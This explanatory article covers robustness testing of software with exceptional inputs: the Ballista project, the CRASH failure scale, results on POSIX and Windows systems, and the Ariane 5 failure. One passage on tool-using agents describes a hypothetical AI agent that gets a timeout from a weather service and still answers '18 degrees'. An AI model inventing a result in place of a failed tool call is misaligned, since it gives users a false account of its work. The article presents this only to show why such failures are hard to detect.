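# Exceptional-input robustness testing and the neglect of error-handling code

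## What are exceptional inputs and error-handling code?

In robustness testing, engineers give a program invalid or unexpected inputs and record how it fails. These inputs are exceptional, meaning that the component receiving them was not designed to process them. The standard example is a null pointer (a memory address that points at nothing), and another is a file that the program has already closed. Error-handling code, or an error handler, runs after a component signals that something went wrong.

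The best-known measurements come from two universities. In the late 1990s, Carnegie Mellon's Ballista project automated robustness tests and ran them on whole operating systems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a 2014 study by Yuan, Luo and colleagues at Toronto, traced 92% of the catastrophic failures in its sample to wrong handling of errors that the software had already signalled. The same questions have since come up for AI agents, language models that pursue a task by calling external tools and reading the results, because those tools also fail.

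The IEEE's 1990 glossary of software terms, standard 610.12, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, based Ballista on this definition. "Correctly" needs interpretation, since a request to store data nowhere has no correct answer. In practice, a robust component rejects the request in a way the caller can detect, and everything else keeps running.

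### One call, two buffers

An operating system manages a machine's hardware and shares it among running programs, each of which is a task with memory of its own. A program that needs something from the operating system makes a system call. The one for reading a file has three arguments:

```
read(file, buffer, length)
```

Here `file` is a number that the operating system issued when the program opened the file. `buffer` is a pointer, the address in memory where the bytes should go, and `length` is the largest number of bytes to copy.

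Suppose the file holds 250 bytes and the program has a 100-byte buffer. The first two calls to `read` each copy 100 bytes and return 100. The third returns 50, and the fourth returns 0, which means end of file. According to the Linux manual page *read(2)*, a count smaller than the program requested is not an error, so the caller must distinguish several outcomes even when the inputs are valid. If the call fails, `read` returns −1 and the system stores an error code in a variable named `errno`, such as EBADF if the file is not open for reading or EFAULT if the buffer lies outside the memory that the program may use. Programmers call a value that signals success or failure this way a return code.

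The same call can also receive a null pointer as its buffer. Such a pointer usually comes from an earlier error. CMU SEI's *POS54-C. Detect and handle POSIX library errors*, a coding rule for C programmers, explains that standard library functions return either a valid value or one that indicates an error. The memory-allocation function returns a null pointer when it cannot allocate memory. If the programmer wrote no check for that, the next line passes the null pointer to `read`, and the earlier error signal becomes the exceptional input.

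What happens next depends on the system. In the best case, `read` returns −1 with the code EFAULT, and the calling program can free some memory and try again, or tell the user. Portable programs can't count on this. The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems, leaves the effect of a null pointer undefined unless a function's description defines it, and warns that nobody can guarantee reliable detection of a bad address. If detection fails, the operating system may send the program a signal, which by default crashes it. According to the GNU C Library's *Error Codes*, programs on GNU/Hurd, a less common system, never get EFAULT and receive the signal instead.

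A bad argument can also cause a hang, in which the call never returns and the caller can detect the failure only by how much time has passed. Kropp and colleagues saw relatively few hangs on the ten operating systems they tested. In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) extended the tests to 15 systems and found ways to hang a task, as well as ways to crash the entire system with a single call.

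The remaining failure is a false report of success. If `length` is zero, `read` may skip its error checks and return 0, whatever the buffer. A caller that computed the zero by mistake will treat this as the end of the file. Kropp and colleagues found the same pattern in `write`. On several systems, a length of zero made it return normally regardless of the other arguments, which hid errors such as a null buffer that would crash the program with an ordinary length. *"(null)" is a bad idea* (2015) describes a more familiar case. On some operating systems, a C program that tries to print a null pointer as text prints the word "(null)" and exits successfully. The post treats carrying on after such an error as an anti-pattern, but makes an exception for rockets, planes and cars, where a software crash may crash the vehicle.

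Kropp and colleagues put all exceptional inputs into one class, whether or not a specification covered them. They argued that most of the functions they tested could plausibly return an error code for a broad range of such inputs. Their results therefore measure something stricter than conformance to the standard. For example, the standard leaves the handling of a null pointer undefined, so an operating system that crashes on one breaks no rule, and its vendor can fairly blame the program that passed the pointer.

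### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability researchers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are interchangeable in everyday speech. A fault is the root cause, such as a programming mistake or a broken disk. An error is the abnormal state or signal that the fault produces, and a failure is what a user or operator notices. In the example above, the fault is the missing check after the request for memory. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) would call this fault dormant while the machine has memory to spare, which may be for years, and active when the memory runs out. The error is first the null pointer where a buffer address belongs and then the EFAULT that `read` returns, and the failure is that the document will not open.

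Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. One reason is that an error handler deals with them first, and Yuan and colleagues call this code the last line of defense. But a handler can only deal with errors that reach it. Avizienis and colleagues define an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to failure, whether or not any component has detected it. Yuan and colleagues give examples of signaled errors, such as an error return from a system call. When an operation falsely reports success, the state is wrong, but no handler runs because nothing signals the error.

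Programming languages have two main ways to signal an error. With return codes, the usual method in C, the caller is supposed to compare the result with the error value, but a programmer can leave the comparison out. Java and many newer languages use exceptions. An exception interrupts the normal sequence of statements and transfers control to the nearest matching catch block, which is code written to handle that kind of error. If no catch block matches, the running thread ends. An exception is therefore harder to overlook than a return code, although a programmer can still ignore it by writing an empty catch block.

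Distributed systems also have to handle the failure of whole machines. A distributed system consists of many computers, called nodes, that cooperate over a network to provide one service, such as a database too big for any single machine. Its designers expect nodes to break, so they keep spare copies of data and equipment and switch to a healthy copy when one stops working, which is called failover. This form of error handling assumes that the spare will not break for the same reason at the same time.

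The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, running software carried over from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than its predecessor, and a value related to that velocity grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this and protected four. They left this one unprotected to limit the processor's workload and because they believed it could not grow so large. The failed conversion raised an exception, and the software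 did what the specification required for any exception: it recorded the details and shut the processor down. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up. The Board judged that the shutdown was what finally proved fatal. The shutdown rule was designed with random hardware faults in mind, for which it makes sense to switch off a broken unit and use the other. Testing the units with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the problem, but no one had done so. The Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the shutdown would be removed.

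### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Most testing covers expected use. To estimate reliability, testers run a program under a representative workload and count how often it fails. Kropp and colleagues point out that such a workload may never include the odd values that a bug in another module would send, or unusual operating conditions. They also cite a textbook figure that in some mature test suites, tests of invalid conditions outnumber tests of valid ones by four or five to one. But someone has to think of each invalid condition, and a programmer who missed a case while writing the code is likely to miss it again while writing the tests.

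Coverage looks like a remedy. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that a test suite executes, and a low figure does reveal an error handler that no test has ever run. It cannot reveal a handler that nobody wrote. Take the two lines at the root of the null-pointer example:

```
buffer = malloc(100);
read(file, buffer, 100);
```

A single run on a machine with free memory executes both lines, so statement coverage is 100%. The missing check doesn't lower this figure because it counts only statements that exist.

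Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can return success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code that calls it has one branch for the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, exercise both branches and give full coverage. Only a third test, for the recoverable error, exposes the bug. It adds no coverage, so a team that pruned its tests by coverage would delete it.

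Finding missing code requires a method that starts from the inputs. Philip Koopman, whose research group built Ballista, writes on his blog, betterembsw, that coverage methods examine existing code, while robustness testing finds places where code for an exceptional situation is missing. He extends this contrast to mutation testing, in which engineers plant small bugs in a program to see whether an existing test suite catches them. Mutation testing can reveal weak tests even when coverage is perfect, but it also starts from existing code.

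Robustness testing is a form of fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to observe the response. Classical fault injection flips bits in memory or corrupts the compiled program to imitate failing hardware. Ballista works at the boundary between components, passing a function a mixture of good and bad arguments through an ordinary call, as a faulty module might. Fuzzing is similar but uses random inputs, whereas Ballista draws on a prepared list of troublesome values, so it tries a null pointer right away instead of relying on chance to produce one.

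An automatic test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether a response was right. A complete oracle for `read` would need the correct result for every combination of arguments, and for commercial software such a specification is often unavailable or too expensive to write. Kropp and colleagues used an almost trivial oracle, which required only that the function not crash or hang. A test program can check through the operating system whether a task ended abnormally, and can detect hangs with a timer. However, a function that fails silently, by wrongly reporting success, also passes this test. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, by Koopman, Sung and colleagues, had introduced the CRASH severity scale in 1997. The scale has a class for silent failures, but Ballista could not detect them in 1998.

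Even that crude oracle loses most of its value with an AI agent. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model as text. If the tool fails, that text may be an error message, an empty string or a plausible wrong number. Unless the surrounding software handles the failure first, what happens next depends on what the model writes, rather than on a catch block as in a conventional program. The model nearly always writes something. For example, an agent that asks a weather service for a temperature, receives a timeout and answers "18 degrees" has neither crashed nor hung. A tester can detect the error only by knowing that the service never supplied that temperature.

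## How can a wrong response to a bad input be graded?

An oracle that only detects crashes and hangs can't distinguish a call that freezes the whole computer from one that ends a single program. The finer CRASH scale, from Koopman and colleagues, is named for its five classes: Catastrophic, Restart, Abort, Silent and Hindering.

The scale grades failures from a buyer's point of view. At the time, builders of mission-critical systems were turning to general-purpose commercial operating systems to save money, and they rarely had the source code. They could see what a bad call did to their own programs, but not which line of the operating system was wrong. Koopman and colleagues therefore graded the effect on the user and left the vendor to find the cause.

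### The five classes

A response counted as a failure if the call gave the wrong success or error code, ended the program abnormally or never returned. On the test computer, a process named Benchmark made the calls, and a process named Starter launched Benchmark and restarted it when necessary. A third process, Watchdog, monitored both processes from a second computer.

| Class | What happens | Example | How the set-up detects it |
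|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system or more than one task crashes or hangs | One call freezes the machine | Benchmark and Starter both stop responding |
| Restart | The calling task hangs | `write` never returns | Benchmark stops responding, but the operating system still lists it as active |
| Abort | The calling task ends abnormally | `read` uses a null pointer and the program crashes | Benchmark has ended |
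| Silent | The call reports no error when it should | `open` accepts a null file name and returns success | The log shows a success where an error belongs |
| Hindering | The call returns the wrong error code | `read` blames the buffer when only the file is bad | The log shows a code that does not fit the inputs |

An operating system should confine the effects of a bad call to the task that made it. In a Catastrophic failure, the effects spread beyond that task, and someone usually has to reset the machine. The 2014 Toronto study uses the lowercase term "catastrophic failure" differently, for a failure that denies all or most users normal access to a distributed system. That can happen without any operating system crashing.

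A memory violation is an Abort failure only if the program ends instead of receiving an error code. If the operating system catches the violation and `read` returns EFAULT, the response is correct.

In a Hindering failure, a call returns a wrong error code, which misleads the caller's error handler. For example, a program might pass `read` a good buffer and a closed file and get back EFAULT, the code for a bad buffer address. The handler might then allocate a new buffer and try the closed file again. If the buffer and the file are both bad, a code for either is acceptable. Koopman and colleagues classed a code as Hindering only if it fell outside the range of reasonable answers.

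### How the set-up told the classes apart

Watchdog needed its own computer because a crashed machine can't record the crash. Starter opened two network connections to Watchdog, one for itself and one for Benchmark, then sent regular "I'm alive" messages, or heartbeats. After each call, Benchmark checked the return value, looked up the error code if there was one, and sent the result to Watchdog to log.

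If Benchmark stopped responding, Watchdog waited for a time-out and then checked whether the process was still active. If it was, it had hung, and the failure was a Restart. If the process had ended, the failure was an Abort, and Watchdog signaled Starter to relaunch Benchmark. Testing could resume at any point in the list. Starter made none of the test calls, so it served as a control. If it had stopped too, the damage had spread beyond the calling task, and Watchdog recorded a system crash.

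A time-out can't prove that a call would never have returned, so the researchers set a cautious limit. Waiting for time-outs took most of the running time, but a full run still finished in under an hour. The method needed no special hardware or changes to the operating system. Earlier fault-injection tools had depended on a particular platform, which made systems hard to compare, whereas the 1997 tests used ordinary system calls.

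Silent and Hindering failures left everything running. To find them, someone had to go through the log and decide which results were wrong.

### Five operating systems in 1997

To choose the system calls, the researchers counted those made by the most-used tools on a graduate student's Unix workstation, including a text editor, a compiler and an image viewer. The most frequent were `read`, `write`, `open`, `close`, `stat`, `fstat` and `select`.

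They then listed test values for each type of argument. The seven file handles (the numbers that identify open files) included −1 and the handles of a closed file and a deleted file. The nine buffers included a null pointer, the last byte of a 16-byte buffer and memory the program had already freed. The eight lengths included 0, −1 and one byte more than 16 memory pages. The researchers chose these values by intuition, partly to imitate plausible bugs and partly to probe the machine's memory protection. The lists also included valid values, so some combinations were valid calls.

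Every combination became a test. This gave 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 cases for `read` and another 504 for `write`, which takes the same three arguments. `open` had 495, `stat` 81, `fstat` 63 and `close` 7. These six add up to 1,654, but the paper gives a total of 2,059. The missing 405 probably belong to `select`, which waits for activity on several files at once. The paper includes `select` among the chosen calls and lists values for its arguments, but the table of cases has no row for it.

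The five systems were Mach, HP-UX (Hewlett-Packard's Unix), the real-time systems QNX and LynxOS, and FTX, which ran on Stratus high-availability computers. The researchers could not test `open` on QNX because of a compiler limitation. They considered operating systems a fairly favorable case for commercial software because so many application developers had already used them and reported bugs.

All the systems except FTX had Restart failures. None of the five had a Catastrophic failure in the releases tested, although an earlier version of Mach had produced 92. QNX had many Aborts. Koopman and colleagues, who had been in touch with the company's support staff, attributed these to a testing approach that treated exceptional inputs as bugs in the application, a view they conceded had some truth in it. Stratus had carefully tested FTX under both normal and exceptional conditions, and it was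 substantially more robust. FTX still had Silent failures, and a buyer who mainly wanted to avoid them would have done better with QNX.

The experiment was small but became a standard reference. *A Perspective on Three Decades of Software Robustness Assessment* (Laranjeiro, 2022), a review of 145 works from 1990 to 2020, uses the experiment as the classic example. About three quarters of those works injected faults, and more than half used invalid inputs.

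### Which failure is worst?

For a workstation user, the CRASH scale lists failures from most to least severe. Losing the whole machine is worse than losing one program, and a misleading error code is a nuisance by comparison.

Software developers may care more about Silent failures. An error code returned by a bad call points to the bug. If the call reports success instead, the program keeps using the bad data, and the first visible symptom may appear in a different part of the program or only after the product has shipped.

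Fault-tolerant systems change the order again, because their designers usually assume that components fail fast, stopping at once and visibly when they go wrong. For example, a database might have a primary server and a spare, and the primary might pass a bad pointer to `write`.

- If the result is an Abort, the primary's program ends, the monitoring software notices and the spare takes over.
- If it is a Restart failure, the primary is stuck but still running, and customers wait until a time-out expires.
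- If it is a Silent failure, the primary may confirm a payment that it never stored, and the spare stays idle because nothing appears to be wrong.

An Abort, which ranks above Silent on the workstation, is therefore the least harmful of these outcomes. Catastrophic failures divide similarly, since an outright crash is easier to detect than a freeze.

Stopping quickly helps only if the backup can handle the input that stopped the primary. If both run identical software, as on Ariane 5, the same input can stop both, so an Abort can be as bad as a Catastrophic failure.

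Because users differ in this way, Koopman and colleagues refused to combine the classes into one weighted score and instead reported a vector of separate counts. In a made-up example, system A has 100 Aborts and no Silent failures, while system B has 20 Silent failures and no Aborts. A workstation user might give each Abort a weight of 3 and each Silent failure a weight of 2. A then scores 300 and B scores 40, so B looks much better. A designer of fault-tolerant systems might choose weights of 1 and 10, which gives A 100 and B 200 and reverses the ranking. A published total would therefore mostly reflect the publisher's choice of weights.

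They did suggest that buyers compare vectors by the most severe class in which systems still had failures, moving down the scale as vendors eliminated each class. In 1997 that meant comparing Restart failures, with Aborts to follow in a later generation. This proposal conflicts somewhat with the argument for a vector, since it assumes the workstation order. The paper also accepts comparisons by the total number of failures, which gives every class the same weight. A buyer with different priorities can ignore both suggestions and still use the vector.

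### Counting failures or counting bugs

Testing every combination inflates the failure count. Each of the nine buffers appears in 7 × 8 = 56 of the `write` cases, so one missing check for a null pointer could cause as many as 56 failures. A system with one such bug might look worse than a system with ten bugs that each affect a single combination.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledged this but defended their count as useful to buyers, who need to know how many opportunities there are to run into a failure and have little use for knowing why the system is broken. Finding root causes is also difficult even with source code and impractical without the vendor's help, so nobody could automate it for general use. And a vendor's score need not stay low for long, because if a single bug causes most of the failures, fixing it will greatly improve the score of the next release.

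The argument about opportunities is the weakest of these. The number of failing combinations depends on which values the testers listed, and they chose those values by intuition. Adding three more invalid pointers to the list of buffers could raise the count without any change to the operating system. The counts also don't measure how often real programs pass a null pointer rather than, for example, a deleted file. A failing combination proves that a failure is possible, but finding 56 of them doesn't make failure 56 times as likely. The researchers advised treating only large differences between systems as significant, which seems right. In their later, larger POSIX tests, they averaged the results by function so that calls with many combinations would not dominate.

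Testers who have the source code can get closer to counting causes. Tigulla and Vieira (2026), in *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, had three language models write robustness tests for two demonstration web shops built from small networked services. The 663 tests led to only 23 distinct failure modes, 9 in one shop and 14 in the other. The researchers defined a failure mode as a combination of the address that received the request, the parameter and the kind of bad value, and checked each one against the source code. For example, when a request to add a product to the cart failed, a missing product number and an empty one counted as two modes.

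This grouping removes most of the repetition, but a failure mode is still not the same as a bug, since one missing check could cause several modes. Tigulla and Vieira also compiled their list from failures their own tests triggered, so the list can be used to compare one set of tests with another, but not to determine how many failure modes all the tests missed.

### Response regions

Even without source code, the pattern of failures can hint at the cause. Koopman and colleagues defined the response to a call as its return value and any error code, and plotted the responses on a grid with one axis for each argument. A response region is a range of inputs that all produce the same response or the same class of failure. It extends the older idea of an "error crystal", which marked where failures occurred but not how severe they were.

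The tests of `write` on QNX combined seven file handles, nine buffers and eight lengths, giving 504 cases. Four of the handles (that of a closed file, that of a deleted file, an altered handle and −1) produced no failures in any of their 288 cases. All the failures occurred in the other 216, where the handle was null or belonged to a file open for reading or for both reading and writing. A null handle is the number 0, which normally refers to standard input, so it can also refer to an open file. Among these 216 cases, the call hung in some where the buffer pointer was null or −1, and several other combinations produced Silent failures.

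The map suggests that QNX rejected a bad handle before it used the buffer, and that the failures came after a handle had passed that check. This is a guess, since the researchers had no access to the source code, but it gives a maintainer somewhere to start. A list of failed test cases would contain the same information but be much harder to read.

File handles, unlike lengths, have no natural order, so the tester's arrangement of the handle axis partly determines whether failures on the map form one block or several scattered ones. An area without failures shows only that the return code was appropriate, not that `write` stored the right bytes.

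Users can also work around a region before the vendor fixes the bug. On QNX, `fstat`, which looks up information about an open file, failed when the file was valid but the buffer pointer was null or −1. (The paper's diagram labels these failures Abort, while its text calls them Restart.) The researchers proposed a wrapper, a small function that programs call instead of the original. In C it might look like this:

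```
int safe_fstat(int file, struct stat *buffer) {
    if (buffer == NULL || buffer == (struct stat *) -1) {
        errno = EFAULT;
        return -1;
    }
    return fstat(file, buffer);
}
```

The caller now gets an ordinary error code that its error handler can deal with. But the wrapper checks for only two addresses, so any other bad pointer still reaches `fstat`.

### Deciding what counts as Silent

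A Silent failure exists only if the call should have reported an error, and someone has to decide that.

Memory errors are hard to grade. Suppose a program passes `write` the address of the last byte in a 16-byte buffer and a length of 16. The call copies that byte and the 15 bytes after it, which belong to something else, and returns 16, so the caller gets no warning of its mistake. Typical hardware protects memory in whole pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and does not detect an overrun that stays within memory the program may use. Koopman and colleagues thought it unreasonable to blame the operating system for missing such overruns. When they counted Silent failures, they considered only accesses to the addresses 0 and −1. They also left out cases such as a `write` of length zero, where ignoring the other arguments can be legitimate.

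These rules make the count fair to vendors, but the count then underestimates how often a bad call goes unreported. A program that overruns its buffer has the same problem whether the operating system or the hardware is responsible. The Silent column therefore measures only part of the risk to users, and it omits the most for fault-tolerant systems, where unreported errors are most dangerous.

Testers also have to judge each call separately, which was feasible for a handful of functions. When Kropp and colleagues extended the tests to 233 functions the following year, they added a sixth outcome, Pass, for a call that exits properly. But they saw no way to detect Silent and Hindering failures at that scale without detailed information about each function. Laranjeiro lists the same difficulty among the main challenges of testing operating systems, noting that some failures are visible only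 from the right observation point and with a good oracle.

Testers of web services often rely on the server's status codes, where 500 or above indicates a server error. Tigulla and Vieira classified every such response as an Abort. This stretches the original 1997 definition, in which an Abort meant that the task had ended, because a server that returns a 500 has often caught the exception and kept running. They did not look for the other classes, which cannot be identified from status codes alone and would have required monitoring inside the application. If one of the shops had accepted an order with an invalid address and returned the code for success, their tests would have recorded no failure.

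## How did Ballista test whole operating systems, and what did it find?

The 1997 experiment covered seven system calls. The POSIX standard defines well over 200 functions, from file access to trigonometry, and writing a test program for each by hand would have taken too much work. Kropp and colleagues generated the test programs automatically from just each function's name and argument types. In 1998 they published results for up to 233 functions on ten operating systems.

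The US defense research agency DARPA funded the project. Dizard (1998), in *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, reported that the agency wanted automated tools to stop commercial software from crashing. Koopman told him that the team chose POSIX because space and military systems used it widely, and because its implementations were mature commercial products, so "nobody could say we were testing student code".

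### Tests built from argument types

Every argument has a data type, such as an integer, a text string or a file handle, and functions share these types. `read` and `write` both take a file handle, a buffer and a length. `memcpy`, which copies memory and doesn't use files, also takes buffers and a length. The 233 functions needed only 20 types. Of those functions, 71 took strings, 63 took buffers and 55 took integers.

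The programmers wrote a list of test values for each type, 190 values in all. They drew on their experience of software defects and their knowledge of how compilers and operating systems behave. The integers included 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the machine can store, and numbers just above and below powers of two. The strings included an empty one, one 64 kilobytes long and one full of awkward formatting codes. Some buffers ended at the edge of the memory the program was allowed to use, so that reading one byte too far would cause a violation.

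Unlike an integer, a handle for an open file needs setup before a test can use it. Each test value therefore came with two short pieces of code, a constructor and a destructor. For "a file open for reading", the constructor creates a file, writes data to it, sets the access permissions and opens it, and the destructor deletes the file after the test. Most test values took no more than 15 lines of C.

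Ballista then tried every combination. For `read`, the procedure was roughly this:

```
for each of the 13 file handles
    for each of the 15 buffers
        for each of the 16 lengths
            run the three constructors
            call read with the three values
            run the three destructors
```

This gives 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. Testing `write` only required changing the function name. Each test ran in its own process, which made failures easier to detect. The whole specification was "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", so Ballista needed no description of what each function was for.

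The work of preparing the tests therefore depended on the number of types, not the number of functions. Once the lists for `read` existed, `write`, `close` and several other functions needed no new ones. If a type had no list, a tester could use the list for a more general type, such as a plain memory pointer instead of a pointer to a special structure, and still get a limited first assessment.

The lists had to include valid values as well as bad ones. If a function rejects a bad file handle immediately, it never touches the buffer, so only a test that combines a good handle with a bad buffer can expose a missing check on the buffer. Kropp and colleagues also found failures they would have missed by varying only one or two arguments at a time.

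Each additional argument multiplies the number of combinations. Most functions had fewer than 5,000, which took less than a minute to run. For the seven functions that had more, Ballista ran a pseudo-random sample of 5,000. When the researchers compared such samples with exhaustive runs, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point. The full suite took about three hours on a workstation.

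Kropp and colleagues left out functions that did not fit the method: those that take no arguments, those that never return (such as `exit`), and those that send signals on purpose (such as `kill`).

### Giving every function equal weight

A plain percentage of failed tests would mostly describe the functions with the most arguments, since they have the most tests. Kropp and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each function and then averaged the percentages. If there are N functions, and function *i* fails fᵢ of its tᵢ tests, the normalised failure rate is:

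```
R = (100% / N) × (f₁/t₁ + f₂/t₂ + ... + f_N/t_N)
```

In a hypothetical operating system with only two functions, `read` fails 1,560 of its 3,120 tests, or 50%, and `close`, whose only argument is a file handle, passes all 13 of its tests. The raw failure rate is 1,560 out of 3,133, or 49.8%, almost the same as for `read` alone. The normalised rate is the average of 50% and 0%, which is 25%. If `read` passed every test and `close` failed all 13, the raw rate would be only 0.4% and the normalised rate 50%.

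The normalised rate is the chance of a failure if someone picks a function at random and then one of its tests at random. No real program calls functions this way. Kropp and colleagues considered weighting each function by how often programs use it, but thought no general weighting would be appropriate because programs differ so much.

Averaging removes part of the inflation that affected the 1997 counts. A null buffer appears in one fifteenth of the `read` tests (13 × 16 = 208), and this share stays the same however many handles and lengths the testers list. The share still depends on which buffers they list, as the 1997 counts did. The tests also include valid calls, which should succeed, so a failure rate of 10% means that more than 10% of the calls with exceptional inputs failed.

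### Results on ten systems

The table lists the systems from lowest to highest normalised rate. The raw rates are the published counts of Abort and Restart failures divided by the number of tests.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with no failure | Raw failure rate | Normalised failure rate | Call that crashed the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 58% | 18.1% | 9.99% | none |
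| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 51% | 19.1% | 11.89% | `setpgid` |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 55% | 18.6% | 12.54% | none |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 58% | 16.5% | 12.62% | `munmap` |
| HP-UX 10.20 | 186 | 49% | 19.5% | 13.05% | `mmap` |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 55% | 16.6% | 14.55% | none |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 47% | 19.8% | 15.07% | none |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 46% | 24.7% | 16.39% | none |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 44% | 25.8% | 20.28% | none |
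| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 37% | 30.6% | 22.69% | none |

Even on the best systems, about four functions in ten failed at least one test. Nearly all the failures were Aborts. Digital Unix, for example, had 18,316 Aborts and 17 Restarts. QNX had by far the most Restarts (655), while Irix and LynxOS had none.

The raw rate is higher than the normalised rate on every system, so the functions with many combinations must have failed more often than the rest. One likely reason is that functions with more arguments have more pointers that can go wrong. The ranking also depends on which rate is used, and by the raw rate Irix comes first and AIX third.

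Three systems each had a function that crashed the whole machine. On HP-UX, `mmap`, which links the contents of a file to a range of memory addresses, caused a system panic followed by an automatic reboot. On Irix, `munmap`, which removes such a link, caused a crash that required a manual restart. On LynxOS, the function was `setpgid`, which assigns a process to a group. Any user's program could have caused these crashes without special privileges.

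The failure rates exclude these Catastrophic failures because crashes made it hard to preserve the test records, so LynxOS has the second-lowest rate in the table even though a single call could crash it. For a server that many people share, that flaw probably matters more than the two-percentage-point difference in failure rate between LynxOS and AIX.

The rates also cover different sets of functions, because Ballista could test only the functions each vendor supplied. Digital Unix and SunOS supported all 233 functions, while FreeBSD supported 175. If the missing functions were unusually fragile, a system that lacked them would look better than it should. This problem doesn't affect the half-point difference between Digital Unix and SunOS.

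Ballista could also extract any test as a small standalone program, which a developer could attach to a bug report. This program reproduced the failure in almost every case the researchers checked. Koopman told Dizard that this was the main advantage over CRASHME, an older suite that bombarded systems with exceptional inputs and overload until they crashed. With Ballista, he said, "we can point to the one input that brought the system down".

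One exception was a crash on an older release, Digital Unix 3.2, in `mq_receive`, which collects messages from other processes. The crash seemed to require two or three test cases in a row. Kropp and colleagues suspected that either one call damaged the system's internal state and a later call crashed it, or the effect of a single call was delayed.

### Windows and Linux

Windows programs use a different interface, called Win32. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports more than two million tests of 237 functions and system calls across six Windows variants, and similar tests on Linux. Very simple C programs could crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE (the edition for handheld and embedded devices) through several functions. The researchers saw no system crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux.

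Among the systems that did not crash, when a test called the operating system directly, Linux was significantly better than NT and 2000 at responding in a way that let the program recover. But NT and 2000 had a more robust C library, a collection of standard routines for text, memory and arithmetic, than Linux, which used the GNU project's version, glibc.

The comparison is more reliable for the C library, because its functions have the same names and arguments on both platforms. Win32 and Linux system calls differ, so testers have to match them by purpose. Shelton and colleagues warned against choosing an operating system based only on one set of tests.

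The 1998 version of Ballista could not detect Silent failures. For Windows, the researchers estimated these failures by running the same test on several variants, which share an interface, and comparing the results. If four variants return an error for a bad handle and a fifth reports success, the fifth has probably failed silently. This method requires several implementations of the same function but no specification.

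Voting can't detect a mistake that all the variants share. If all five report success for a bad handle, the estimate misses five Silent failures. This is a real possibility for products from one company, which may share code. Voting can also raise false alarms, for instance if one variant supports an option that another rejects.

### Is a bad argument the caller's fault?

Many developers would reject this kind of testing because a program that passes a null pointer to `read` has a bug, and that program is what should be fixed. QNX's makers took roughly this view in 1997, and their system had the highest failure rate again in 1998. The POSIX standard partly supports them, since it leaves the effect of most bad pointers undefined. Checks also take time, so they would slow down every correct program to protect the incorrect ones. Koopman conceded to Dizard that the findings were "not necessarily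 bugs in the strict software engineering sense", but he maintained that the systems were not robust.

The objection is most convincing for functions like `longjmp`. A C program can save its current position and later use `longjmp` to return there. If the saved position is garbage, the processor jumps to a meaningless address and the program almost certainly crashes. The standard does not require `longjmp` to recover from this. On Digital Unix, `longjmp` and its variant `siglongjmp` failed every test.

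But these two functions, with failure rates of 100%, add less than 0.9 percentage points to the average across 233 functions. Without them, the rate for Digital Unix would fall from 15.07% to about 14.3%. Kropp and colleagues thought that most of the other functions could plausibly have returned error codes.

The objection fails when the whole system crashes. A bad call to `munmap` that crashes a shared Irix machine also ends the work of users whose programs had no bug. It is reasonable to blame the faulty program's author for the loss of that program, but not for the loss of other users' work.

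The Windows study also weakens the claim that handling exceptional inputs gracefully is impractical. Linux did better on system calls, and Windows NT and 2000 did better on the C library, so each had room to improve in an area where a competitor's working product already did better.

#### Stopping at once or returning an error

Some programmers prefer an Abort to an error code because it stops the program at the bad call, before it can save wrong data, and usually shows the developer where to look. A program that ignores an error code from `read` carries on with whatever was already in the buffer. A vendor that replaces Aborts with error codes may therefore make some badly written programs more dangerous.

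This is a good argument for stopping, but the calling program is in a better position to make that decision than the function it calls. A programmer who wants to stop after an error can do so in two lines:

```
if (read(file, buffer, 100) == -1)
    abort();
```

Turning a crash into an error code is much harder than the reverse. A program can ask the operating system to run a handler when a bad pointer triggers a signal. But by then the function may have stopped halfway through changing its own data, and the handler has no general way to find out how far it got. An error code lets a text editor save the user's work and lets a payment server shut down. If the function crashes instead, both programs will normally end.

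#### The cost of checking

DeVale and Koopman (2002), in *Robust Software*, measured how much the checks slowed software down. Developers had given performance and practicality as their main reasons for leaving software fragile. DeVale and Koopman hardened three systems and improved their robustness by a factor of at least five, which would cut a 15% failure rate to 3% or less. The hardened software ran less than 5% slower in nearly every case, and usually less than 2% slower.

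Fox (2002), in *Notes from E-commerce Dependability Workshop at DSN 2002*, described how the technique worked. The developer directs the compiler to insert checks that run when a function starts, before it has changed anything important. A function that copies memory, for example, first checks its pointers. Developers can add checks for their own data structures, such as whether a list's links are consistent. To save time, the program stores which values it has already checked. If it calls a function a million times with the same buffer, it can skip most of the checking after the first call. The program must delete the stored result when it frees the buffer, or it will accept a pointer that has become invalid.

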